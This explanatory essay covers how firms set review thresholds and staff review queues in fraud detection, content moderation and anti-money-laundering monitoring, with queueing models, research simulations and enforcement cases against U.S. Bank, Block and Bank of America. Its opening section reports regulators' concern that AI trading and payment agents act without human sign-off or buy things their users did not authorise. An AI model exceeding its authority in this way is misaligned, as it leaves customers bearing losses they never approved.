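AI agents can now place orders themselves, so a recommendation may become a transaction before anyone has read it. In December 2025 FINRA, which supervises US brokers, warned firms about agents that act without human sign-off or exceed their intended authority, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. For generative AI more broadly, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists logs of prompts and outputs, records of the model version used, and human review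 with regular checks for errors. Logs and regular checks can reveal a pattern of bad trades only after some have gone through.

Robinhood, a US broker, has let customers connect outside AI agents since May 2026. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the agent can read all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in a separate one. The customer decides how much money to put there, which limits the total loss. A limit on each trade wouldn't do this, because an agent can make a hundred small bad trades.

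At Robinhood, the customer is the first-line reviewer of an agent's trades. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent told to act without approval can place trades without confirmation, and that the customer is responsible for them. Robinhood later added agents that run inside its own app, with trade approvals on by default, according to the comparison site Finder. It was still introducing approvals for outside agents. If a customer disputes a trade, Robinhood's support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

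For card purchases, the controls depend on the amount. Fortune (2026) reports that customers can cap an agent's monthly spending or ask for a notification above a chosen sum. They can also choose to approve every purchase, according to Robinhood (2026). Only the cap and the approval protect the money before it is spent, because a notification alone doesn't stop a purchase.

Customers have not yet tested these controls with much money at stake. Finder reports that they had opened about 200,000 agent trading accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion, or about $8,000 per account. That is trading volume, so the accounts may hold much less. In July, when there were just over 70,000 accounts, The Information found that customers were largely using them to experiment.

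Other firms have ruled out such transactions. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said in one week of October that outside agents may not move customers' money. The ban covers payments of any size, but authorised services can still read balances.

A bank has a good reason for such a ban if it can't estimate the chance that something has gone wrong. It may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An amount limit doesn't solve this. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), an agent can stay within a company card's spending limit and still buy something it wasn't authorised to buy. If an employee asks for a €400 flight and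 the agent books a €400 hotel, a €500 limit won't stop the purchase. But the banks also have a commercial motive, since JPMorganChase and Schwab are developing their own automated services.

Wells Fargo has instead told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). This gives customers a reason to supervise their agents but weakens the bank's reason to do so. If a bank bears only a tenth of the loss from a bad payment, its threshold for reviewing a €10,000 payment rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. Customers would have to catch the bad payments that fall between the two thresholds, and they know much less than the bank about what fraud looks like.

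### Small sums that matter

In the lending example, it is never worth spending €100 to review a €1,000 loan, because a wrong refusal costs the lender only €100 in profit. The applicant may lose far more. If she needs the money to repair the car she drives to work, a refusal could lead to her losing her job.

Suppose a wrong refusal costs the applicant €2,000. A lender that counted her loss as well as its own would approve her automatically if her chance of default were below 20% and refer her to an underwriter if it were between 20% and 95%. Counting only its own costs, the lender declines her at 17%. A loan she can't repay would also hurt her, so referrals should start somewhat below 20%, but an underwriter should still review her application in many cases where the lender would turn her away.

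A lender has little reason to spend €100 on her behalf, but it might accept a cheaper review. If an employee could check one recent payslip for €20, the lender's own costs would justify referring applicants for a €1,000 loan with a default risk between 4% and 80%. This assumes that the payslip settles the question, which it often won't. Still, the example suggests that making reviews cheaper would help small borrowers more than lowering the loan amount at which a full review begins.

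Small losses can also add up if they have one cause. In a public set of card data that Höppner and colleagues used, about a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10. If a review costs €5, it isn't worth reviewing any of these payments individually, even if the bank is certain of the fraud. But if one review could find the common cause of 2,000 payments of €1, the bank should investigate once there is a 0.25% chance that they are fraudulent.

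Small losses from a firm's own mistakes can also add up. If a faulty update made an AI agent lose $50 in each of 200,000 accounts, customers would lose $10 million without any single loss looking serious. Firms therefore need to total losses by shop, software version and lending rule, as well as look at them case by case. Bank examiners already work somewhat like this. FDIC's *Credit Card Lending* describes a business of many similar accounts with small balances, and treats analysis of a bank's policies and procedures as fundamental to examining it.

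In some categories, the harm has almost no relation to the amount. A €50 payment that helps to fund an attack can do immense damage. The same problem arose in New York's case against the payments company Block. If a bank put the harm at €1 million, a €5 review would be worthwhile even at a probability of one in 200,000. No fraud score is accurate at that level, and a threshold that low would send a large share of ordinary payments to review. Banks instead check the names of payers and recipients against official lists, whatever the amount. Many of the matches are innocent because people share names, and someone has to look at each one before the payment can go through.

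## Queues, delay and limited reviewer time

The formulas so far include a fixed cost for each review, such as €5 for an analyst's time. But reviewing one case also delays the cases queued behind it. The cost of that delay is almost nothing in a quiet hour and can far exceed the reviewer's pay when the team is near capacity.

### Why waits grow so fast

Suppose a team can clear 100 cases an hour on average. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. The simplest queueing model treats the team as one fast reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. If *n* cases arrive per hour, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(100 − *n*) hours.

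| Arrivals per hour | Average time per case | Cases waiting or under review | Delay that one extra case causes the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 | 12 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 | 3.8 hours |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 | 99 hours |

Cases wait even when the team has time to spare, because they arrive in bunches and reviewers can't use idle time to review cases that haven't arrived yet. A team that can review 100 cases an hour soon clears a bunch if an average of 80 arrive each hour. If the average is 99, the team can clear only one extra case an hour, so one bunch is still waiting when the next arrives. At an average of 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

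The last column shows the total extra waiting that one more review causes for all the other cases. If each hour that a held payment waits does €1 of harm, one more review costs the bank €5.25 at 80 arrivals an hour and €105 at 99, including the reviewed payment's own wait. For a €10,000 payment, the chance of fraud that justifies a review therefore rises from about 0.05% to about 1%, so a threshold set for quiet periods is too low for busy ones.

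Reviewers in a real team work in parallel, and each case takes longer to handle than in the model. Waits still rise sharply near full capacity, and in small teams they do so at lower utilization. For example, if twenty reviewers each clear 5 cases an hour and are busy 90% of the time, a case takes about 15 minutes when any of them can take it, including 12 minutes for the review itself. If each reviewer works alone in a different language, a case takes 2 hours, so a platform with enough reviewers overall can still be slow in one language, such as Urdu.

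### How a small change overloads a team

Suppose a platform scores 25,000 posts an hour and 0.38% of them fall in the review band. That sends 95 cases an hour to a team that can review 100. Managers then reduce the lower threshold slightly, which brings one more post in every 2,500 into the band. The team now gets 105 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by 5 an hour. After a week, about 840 cases are waiting and a new one takes more than eight hours to reach a reviewer. If the managers restore the old threshold, the backlog shrinks by only 5 cases an hour and takes another week to clear.

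The lower threshold is the more dangerous of the two because 99.5% of posts in the first section's table lay below it. Lowering it even slightly can add many cases to the review queue, most of them harmless. A news event that increases the number of posts by a tenth has nearly the same effect, even if nobody changes the thresholds.

### Facebook's queue simulator

Most of the assumptions behind the simple formula fail for real review teams. Posts arrive in surges, reviewers' shifts end, and the harm from a delay depends on how many people see the post in the meantime. Facebook therefore simulated its queues. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that replays past cases with their arrival times, handling times, views and transfers between queues, using the reviewers' actual schedules and skills. Planners can change one thing, such as the number of reviewers, and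 run the same weeks again. Live experiments were less reliable because reviewers work on several queues, so changing one queue affects the others.

In one example, planners considered giving reviewers in Texas a second queue, which teams in India and the Philippines had been handling. The reviewers had 1,660 hours available, and the second queue would have raised their workload from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Their spare time would have shrunk from 59 hours to 7, about an eighth, so the simple formula predicts waits about eight times as long. In the detailed simulation, the average time to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

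Facebook also used the simulator to decide which cases should come first. One formula ranked cases by their probability of escalation, plus a bonus that grew while they waited. A larger bonus led to fewer missed deadlines but slower handling of the cases most likely to need escalation. Another simulation, of 51 queues, compared finishing the most important category first with dividing reviewers' time by fixed percentages. Finishing the most important category first prevented more harm for the time spent when reviewers were scarce, but fixed percentages prevented more when there were more reviewers. Facebook disguised the numbers on the graphs, so they show only the direction of these effects.

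### Admitting cases according to the queue

QUEST helps managers choose settings in advance. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose a rule that takes the queue into account each time a post arrives. They interpret published accounts of Meta's system as describing two fixed thresholds, which they argue have two problems even if the software's estimates are correct.

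Thresholds on average harm ignore how much posts with the same score differ. Suppose the software can recognise two types of post. Every type A post does 0.1 an hour of harm. Of the type B posts, 90% do 2 an hour of good and 10% do 8 an hour of harm, for an average of 1 an hour of good. A threshold rule sends type A to reviewers because its average is closer to the borderline. But the software already removes every type A post correctly, so reviewers can't improve on it. It leaves up every type B post, which causes an average loss of 0.8 an hour per post that reviewers could prevent.

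Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the number of posts or reviewers. Reviewers get more posts than they can handle in a busy hour, and in a quiet one they sit idle while the software makes mistakes on posts that score just outside the range sent for review.

Lykouris and Weng's model divides time into short periods. The software keeps or removes each post on arrival, and a reviewer may later reverse its decision. The harm from a mistake grows for as long as the mistake stands, because in each period more people see a harmful post or miss a harmless one. Let *m* be the expected loss per period from the software's decision and *L* the post's lifetime, the number of periods in which people would view it. The expected loss is *mL* without a review and *md* with a review after *d* periods, so a review prevents no loss once the post's lifetime is over.

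The rule, called BACID, compares the loss from not reviewing a post with the delay that reviewing it would cause later posts. It estimates this delay from *Q*, the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and admits the post if *βmL* is at least *Q*. The constant *β* converts losses into queue places, and its standard value is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.

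For example, with two types and a longest lifetime of 800 periods, *β* is 1/40. If *m* is 0.5, the rule admits a post with a lifetime of 800 periods when ten or fewer of its type are waiting. It admits a post with a lifetime of 80 periods only when at most one is waiting, since there is less harm left to prevent. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the type with the longest queue, giving extra weight to types that are quick to review.

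Lykouris and Weng judge a rule by its regret, which is how much its average loss exceeds that of an idealised system with the same reviewers but no random bunching. They show that two simple rules can do very badly. Suppose one post arrives every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If the software decides everything alone, the reviewers go unused. If every post joins the queue, the wait grows until it exceeds the posts' lifetimes, and the reviewers are always busy but prevent no harm. A rule that admitted slightly under half the posts could prevent nearly half the harm.

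In such cases, the regret of both simple policies grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime, while BACID's grows at most with the square root of that lifetime. If posts stay in view 100 times as long, the upper bound on BACID's regret rises about tenfold. No policy in a broad class can improve on the square root in the worst case, because a queue short enough to avoid delay will sometimes run empty and waste reviewers' time.

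### The simulations, and what the software never learns

Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods with two types of post. A mostly harmless type arrived in 20% of periods and a borderline type in 40%. Nine reviewers worked during 4,000 of every 5,000 periods, and together they had a 45% chance of finishing a review in each period. Only two worked during the other 1,000, with a 10% chance. On average, the reviewers could review fewer than two-thirds of the posts.

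BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while all five alternatives did much worse. One alternative sent only borderline posts to review, as a pair of thresholds would, but this came to 0.4 posts per period, slightly more than the 0.38 the team could review on average. Another adjusted its admissions to the known arrival rates and staffing but ignored the queue. Its failure suggests that a good staffing forecast isn't enough, because posts still bunch up at random and the rule doesn't adjust when they do. As the posts' lifetime rose from 50 to 500 periods, the alternatives' regret generally rose in proportion.

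Those tests assumed that the average harm of each type of post was already known. In practice, the software has to estimate it from reviewers' decisions, and reviewers see only the posts it sends them. In a second simulation, 50% of text posts and 95% of videos were harmful, but videos had a tenth of the lifetime of text posts. A version of the rule that favoured unfamiliar types admitted some videos to the review queue, but reviewers never reached them because the queue of text posts was always longer. With no reviews to show that videos were harmful, the software left them all up.

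The remedy was to reserve one place in the queue for a post of a type that the software could not yet classify as keep or remove, and to review that post first. From these reviews, the software soon learned to remove videos. Reserving one place is a small precaution that a firm could adopt without the rest of the method.

The simulations were small and followed the model's own assumptions, so they show that ignoring the queue can make results worse, but not how much a platform would gain by accounting for it. The model assumes that reviewers are perfect, that the platform knows each post's lifetime, and that a post does the same harm in every period. The long waits in cross-check showed that most views come early, so the first hours of delay matter more than the model implies.

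Another objection is that such a rule is unfair, because the author of a wrongly removed post might get a review at noon but not at eight in the evening. A fixed threshold applies the same standard at both times, but a place in the queue helps little if nobody reviews the post in time. People could also flood the queue with borderline posts until the rule stopped admitting more, and then post what they wanted to get through. The model takes arrivals as given, so it can't show how well the rule would withstand this.

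### Dividing fraud cases among analysts

Fraud teams must also decide which analyst gets which case. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built *FiFAR*, a public dataset for testing ways to do this. It combines a million synthetic applications for bank accounts with the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. Some analysts rely heavily on the model's score, some use only a few details of each application, and some are especially likely to reject honest older applicants. Each can take only a limited number of cases from a batch, and in some tests half of the analysts are absent.

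The simplest method tested declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores. It assigned the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts reached capacity, and accepted the rest. The analysts' capacity therefore determined the lower threshold for review. Two other methods predicted which mistakes each analyst would make and assigned cases accordingly.

With the full mix of analysts, the simple method did best. Its loss was between 746 and 768, counting each missed fraud as 1 and each wrong refusal as about a nineteenth of that. The loss was between 765 and 790 for the other two methods, and 918 for the model alone. Alves and colleagues suggest that the analysts' past decisions included too few frauds to learn from. But assigning whole batches by predicted mistakes beat the simple method in some tests with only one kind of analyst, such as those who used few details and were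 easier to predict.

In one pair of tests, letting analysts review 50% of a batch instead of 20% reduced the simple method's loss only from 752 to 749. The extra cases had lower scores and so contained few frauds, and the analysts probably offset much of the benefit of catching those by refusing honest applicants. A firm in this position would gain little by hiring more analysts to review lower-scoring cases.

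A later method from the same group predicted analysts' mistakes more successfully. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) train one model to estimate the chance that each analyst is right about each case. Training requires only one analyst's decision per past case. A solver then assigns the whole batch of cases at once, within everyone's workload limits.

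A small example shows why this beats taking cases one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben can each review one case.

| | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 95% | 90% |
| Second case | 90% | 60% |

Ana is better than Ben at both cases, but her advantage is much larger on the second. If the system gives the first case to the better analyst, Ana takes it and Ben gets the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the assignments raises the expected number to 1.80.

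In tests with teams of nine synthetic analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% across six combinations of alert volumes and error costs. The system had about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst. Unlike in the original learning to defer, the classifier is trained separately, so it still works when analysts are away.

Both studies limit how many cases an analyst can take from a batch, but neither accounts for how long a case waits. In both, reviewing the last case in a batch is as useful as reviewing the first. That is reasonable for account applications that can wait until the afternoon, but not for payments that leave within minutes.

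### Half an hour to stop a transfer

Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, completes about 5.9 billion transfers a month within seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse them. In 2025, the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in fraud claims that banks had accepted, because fraudsters usually move the money within minutes. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody has decided by then, the transfer goes through, so when the queue is too long, some suspicious transfers are completed without review.

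*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this system with 1.08 million accounts and 20-day test periods. One rule used two fixed thresholds. It sent transfers above the first to analysts and blocked those above the second. A queue-aware rule sent fewer transfers to analysts as the queue grew, but never blocked any without review. The fixed rule produced enough alerts to keep about five analysts busy. The table gives averages over ten runs. Money lost means the share of the victims' money that nobody stopped or recovered. Without any checks, it was 78%.

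| Analysts | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13% | 22% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 18% | 22% | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 29% | 24% | 59% | 3% |
| 3 | 34% | 32% | 77% | 12% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule clearly performed better than the queue-aware rule. As the team shrank, alerts expired under the fixed rule and its advantage disappeared. The queue-aware rule appeared to perform better with four analysts, but ten further runs didn't confirm this. Over twenty runs with three analysts, the two rules performed practically equally.

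Four analysts with enough work for five should be able to handle about 80% of it, yet 59% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, probably because the simulated analysts took the oldest alert first. In an overloaded queue, the oldest alert is about to expire, so an analyst may spend several minutes on a transfer that goes through before she decides. A bank could avoid some of this waste by skipping alerts with too little time left, or by starting with the largest sums at risk.

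The comparison somewhat favors the fixed rule, because only that rule could block transfers automatically. Blocking takes no analyst time and explains much of the fixed rule's success with a full team. A rule that both blocked the worst transfers and accounted for the queue might well do better than either, but Zeimarani and colleagues left finding the best rule to a later paper.

The tie with three analysts also depends on every bank using the same rule. The fixed rule stopped 24% of the victims' money when they sent it, compared with 40% for the queue-aware rule. The fixed rule made up the difference by catching later transfers between the fraudsters' accounts. For a bank acting alone with a small team, the 24% and 40% figures are the better guide, and they favour the queue-aware rule.

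Staff schedules mattered as much as the choice of rule. With six analysts' hours spread evenly over day and night, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired and victims lost 27% of their money. Matching the same hours to when transfers usually arrive, which a bank can do without hiring anyone, reduced expired alerts to 2% and the loss to 12%.

The queue-aware rule failed when Zeimarani and colleagues made the fraud scores less reliable, because many scores then bunched just below 1. The rule could not raise its threshold above 0.999, so every transfer scoring above that level still produced an alert, however long the queue, and 99% of alerts expired. A variant that sent analysts only the highest-scoring share of transfers, and reduced that share as the queue grew, still worked with the same scores and failed only when they became much worse.

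With five times as much fraud and the same six analysts, every rule that checked transfers stopped only 9% to 16% of the victims' money before it left.

These results show how the parts of the system interact, but they don't predict what a real bank would lose. The simulator reproduces the 2025 recovery rate fairly well (9.6% against the actual 9.0%), but not the early 2026 rate (11.4% against 14.2%). The fraud scores are probably better than those of real banks. Zeimarani and colleagues had no data on how analysts work, so they assumed that a review typically takes six minutes. If it took twelve, six analysts would do the work of three, and a bank that expected the results in the top row of the table would get those in the bottom row.

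### Reviewers in a hurry

All these models assume that a busy reviewer judges as well as a rested one. Lykouris and Weng's reviewers never err. The synthetic analysts in the two Feedzai studies err more on some cases than others, but their error rate doesn't rise over a long batch. In PixSim, an analyst who reviews a real scam stops it 55% of the time if the victim was tricked into paying and 85% if someone hijacked the account, however many alerts are waiting. Zeimarani and colleagues mention one exception, FALCON, a 2026 method that models analysts' fatigue.

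Managers often respond to a backlog by asking reviewers to work faster, but this can cause more errors than leaving the excess cases to the software. Suppose 110 cases arrive each hour, and a team can review 100 with a 10% error rate or hurry and review 120 with a 20% error rate. If the team hurries, it keeps up with all 110 cases but gets 22 wrong each hour. If it keeps its usual pace and leaves the other ten cases to the software, it gets ten wrong. Even if the software gets half of its cases wrong, the total is only 15.

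Mistakes can also create new work. If half of them return to the same team as appeals, and reviewers make mistakes at the same rate on those appeals, the hurried team receives about 122 cases an hour but can clear only 120, so the backlog starts to grow again.

The review band should shrink as reviewers make more mistakes, so a firm whose reviewers make mistakes because they are rushing should send them fewer cases, which would also let them slow down. The firm can check for this problem by mixing cases with known answers into the queue and comparing error rates in busy and quiet hours.

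## Thresholds set to fit the number of staff

Raising the lower threshold is the quickest way to shorten an overloaded review queue, and it requires no hiring. This is often sensible for an afternoon, and queue-aware rules do it automatically. It becomes a failure when a firm first decides how many reviewers to employ, then sets its thresholds to produce only as many alerts as they can handle, and keeps those thresholds for years regardless of the risk in the cases below them.

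Banks are especially likely to set thresholds this way when monitoring for money laundering. A bank that misses a card fraud often has to refund the customer, but one that misses laundering may lose nothing, since launderers pay fees like other customers. In the earlier formula for the lower threshold, *r*/*b*, the bank's loss from a missed case (*b*) may be little more than the risk of a fine.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces the law that creates that risk. US banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money is criminal or that the payment has no lawful purpose. They generally have 30 days from first detecting the facts to file a report, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). The duty does not depend on how many investigators a bank employs.

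### How a cap moves the threshold

Suppose a bank has 30 investigators who each handle 100 alerts a month. To avoid a backlog, it investigates the 3,000 highest-scoring alerts and drops the rest. Its threshold is then whatever score the 3,000th alert has. If the bank's business grows by half and its customers behave as before, 4,500 alerts a month will reach the old threshold and the bank will drop 1,500 of them, even though they are just as suspicious as alerts it used to investigate. The bank will also drop the most alerts when crime is rising. If a new laundering ring pushes the number of alerts that reach the old threshold to 6,000, the bank will investigate only half of them.

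With only 30 investigators, taking the top 3,000 alerts is still better than taking any other 3,000. But the bank also chooses how many investigators to employ. By the cost rule, it should keep hiring as long as the next alert below the threshold is worth more than it costs to investigate. A bank that sets its threshold to fit its staff can't tell whether it should hire more unless it looks at some of the alerts it drops.

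### U.S. Bank

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank set its monitoring software to produce a certain number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until July 2014. The software used 22 rules, called queries, to search transactions for signs of money laundering, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six queries that produced the most. An employee's notes recorded that the number of alerts reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

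For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. It had only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, and it paid them so little that competitors were hiring them away. In December 2009 the officer in charge of its anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". He projected a 47% rise in alerts and wrote that the bank would soon have to review more of them, but the chief compliance officer limited the monitoring to what the existing staff could handle.

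Under another setting, once an account had produced an alert, a query could not produce another for 90 days, however suspicious the account's later activity looked. In 2013 a limited review of three queries estimated that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. The bank also left many alerts unreviewed. A June 2013 review of wire transfers found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

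From 2007 the bank ran below-threshold tests to see whether it was missing suspicious activity because of its alert limits. Staff sampled alerts from just below the limits, which nobody would normally have investigated, and had investigators work them. In November 2011 staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report.

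Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests because they kept exposing a problem it wasn't fixing. The managers almost certainly understood the results, since the anti-money-laundering officer had written in 2009 that a regulator could easily argue that such tests should lead the bank to review more alerts.

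FinCEN did not publish the size of the samples or the share of alerts above the caps that led to reports. The 50% also applies only to alerts just below the limits, so it can't be extended to all the alerts the bank suppressed. Even so, it is very high for alerts the bank had judged not worth investigating.

The bank later had to review old transactions, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, and found that suppressing alerts had kept it from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity. It filed 1,528 late reports as a result. Those figures reflect the 90-day rule as well as the caps. Including the bank's other monitoring failures, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million.

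The bank's federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. Employees avoided telling the OCC about the caps. In 2013 staff drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the compliance chief removed the reference to the caps.

The penalty in 2018 was $185 million. If an extra investigator had cost $100,000 a year, that sum would have paid for 370 of them for five years, so the caps were a bad deal for a bank that got caught. A manager might still have favored them, because they kept down this year's spending, while a fine might never come and shareholders would pay it if it did. That may be why FinCEN also fined an individual, Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 in 2020. Two of his subordinates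 had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate.

### Block

Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, also had too few people to review its alerts, but it let the alerts pile up. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* of April 2025 describes a backlog that grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. If that took two years, the backlog grew by about 200 alerts a day.

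Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would produce and how many staff it would need. It had also installed new monitoring tools, which produced more alerts. Better detection without more analysts can therefore make a firm slower to act on what it detects. Block's own procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it. Between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began and 129 before Block filed a report, with some reports taking more than a year.

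Unlike Block, U.S. Bank had no backlog for the regulator to count, because the alerts dropped under its caps never entered a queue. A short queue is therefore poor evidence that a firm has enough reviewers.

New York also objected to thresholds that Block used for bitcoin transfers. Block bought data on a bitcoin wallet's exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, which is roughly the share of its money that came from or went to them. For data from one of its two suppliers, Block's system issued an alert only if the recipient's exposure was above 1%, and automatically blocked the transfer only if it was above 10%.

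A percentage is an odd measure for this purpose because clean money lowers it. The wallets in the table are invented, and each has handled $5,000 connected with terrorism.

| Total handled by the wallet | Exposure | What happens to a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 25% | Blocked |
| $100,000 | 5% | Alert, but no automatic block |
| $1 million | 0.5% | No alert |

The New York State Department of Financial Services pointed out that sending any amount to a terrorism-connected wallet is illegal, and faulted Block for setting its thresholds above zero without a risk analysis to support them. Such an analysis might have justified some threshold above zero, because a busy wallet that serves thousands of people could have a trace of exposure to almost anything, and an alert for every trace would make the serious ones hard to find. Block had a backlog of 169,000 alerts, which gave it an obvious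 motive to avoid more, though the regulator did not find that staffing determined these thresholds. Block paid a $40 million penalty, which also covered other failings.

### Bank of America

On 13 October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America. The total consists of a $1.2 billion FinCEN penalty, which includes $750 million that the bank owes to the OCC, and an $11.6 million settlement over sanctions. The bank admitted that it wilfully broke the law between January 2018 and July 2025. FinCEN notes that "wilfully" in these civil cases can mean no more than reckless disregard.

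The OCC found that Bank of America's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions, which led to large numbers of late reports. It also found that the bank had known for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), this failure continued more than a year after a December 2024 order to fix the bank's compliance programme. The bank reported over $5 billion in suspicious transactions late, and must now have an outside firm help it search for more, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026). People on sanctions lists were able to make payments and withdraw money, partly because the bank's alerts were poorly calibrated.

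Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that Treasury investigators also found the bank had relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks to identify suspicious activity. Any bank could easily check for this problem. If outsiders keep asking about customers whom the bank's software never sent to an investigator, its thresholds are probably too high or its rules target the wrong things.

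In its *Consent Order* (2024), the OCC found that the bank's monitoring system lacked appropriate thresholds for deciding when alerts should lead to an investigation, and that the bank had not put enough resources into investigations. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes one of these thresholds. The SEC, the US securities regulator, brought the case against Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America that relied on the bank's monitoring. The bank's software grouped related alerts, including employee referrals, and gave each group a risk score. Groups that scored 20 or more went to investigators. Groups that scored below 20 waited for further alerts that might raise their score, and any alert that had not reached an investigator after 13 months expired.

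Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled the groups below the threshold of 20 and estimated what share would lead to reports if investigated. From at least April 2020, the estimated share was high for certain groups below the threshold, and in some instances higher than for groups above it. The companies did not lower the threshold until December 2023. Merrill paid $7.5 million without admitting the findings.

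If cases below the threshold have a higher yield than cases above it, the score is ranking cases badly, which is a worse problem than a misplaced threshold. A shortage of staff doesn't excuse the bad ranking. Suppose investigators work 1,000 groups with a yield of 10% while another 1,000 with a yield of 30% expire unread. If they worked the second 1,000 instead, the same investigators would file 300 reports rather than 100.

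Neither the OCC's 2024 findings nor the SEC's give the reason for Bank of America's threshold, so they don't show that staffing determined it. U.S. Bank's own staff, by contrast, wrote that the number of alerts followed the number of employees. Treasury did accuse Bank of America of minimising compliance resources while putting revenue first, Akiva reports. The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems. It has also reshuffled staff in response, according to Azhar, Basil and Schroeder (2026), in *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work*.

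### If most alerts are false positives

Banks have a serious argument for caps because most alerts are false positives. Suppose 95% of a bank's alerts concern innocent customers, a rate often quoted in the industry. If the bank drops 1,000 alerts at random, it loses about 50 reports and avoids about 950 pointless investigations. If the scores rank cases well, it will drop the weakest alerts and may lose only ten reports.

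The uncertain value of each report strengthens the argument. A suspicious activity report records a bank's suspicion, and many may lead to nothing. FinCEN did not say how many of U.S. Bank's 1,528 late reports helped to catch anyone. Investigators also have reasons to file when in doubt, because regulators punish banks for failing to file. That pressure must be especially strong in a look-back after regulators have stepped in, so the number of late reports may overstate what the bank missed.

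But a false-positive rate covers only the alerts that a bank investigates, so it doesn't show how many reportable cases a cap drops. At U.S. Bank, half of the sampled alerts just below the caps led to reports, so the caps were dropping many alerts that mattered, whatever the false-positive rate above them. Pressure to file in doubtful cases probably inflated this figure less than it did the look-back's results, because the bank's own staff produced the figure years before the penalty, for managers who would have preferred a lower number. However, FinCEN chose it as an example for its case against the bank, and other years may have looked better.

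A good threshold can also produce a high false-positive rate. If an investigation costs $100 and a report is worth $2,500 to the public, the bank should investigate any alert with at least a 4% chance of leading to a report. About 96% of the alerts just above that threshold will be false, but they are still worth investigating. Lowering the false-positive rate with better software, and not just a higher threshold, is still worthwhile because it frees investigators for other cases.

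Some banks now let software close alerts instead of capping them. In May 2026 the OCC took action against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, whose payment business had grown significantly since 2020. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) reports that the OCC found weak staffing and an automated system that closed a very high percentage of all alerts, including some that should have gone to a person. A high closure rate isn't itself a fault if nearly all the alerts are false, but, as with a cap, the bank needs to know what is among the alerts that nobody reads.

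### What below-threshold testing can settle

A below-threshold test lets a bank and its supervisor discuss whether particular alerts are worth investigating, instead of a general question they can argue about indefinitely. The example below continues with 30 investigators who each handle 100 alerts a month, at a cost of $100 per alert. The bank has sampled alerts from three ranges of scores below its threshold.

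| Alerts | Number a month | Share that lead to a report | Cost per report found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 3,000 | 10% | $1,000 |
| Just below it | 2,000 | 8% | $1,250 |
| Further below | 4,000 | 2% | $5,000 |
| Lowest scores | 10,000 | 0.2% | $50,000 |

If a report is worth $2,500, the bank should lower its threshold by one range. It would find 160 more reports a month and need 20 more investigators. Its false-positive rate would rise from 90% to 90.8%, so a manager with a target for that rate would resist the change. The bank would still miss about 100 reports a month below the new threshold, but finding them would cost more than they are worth.

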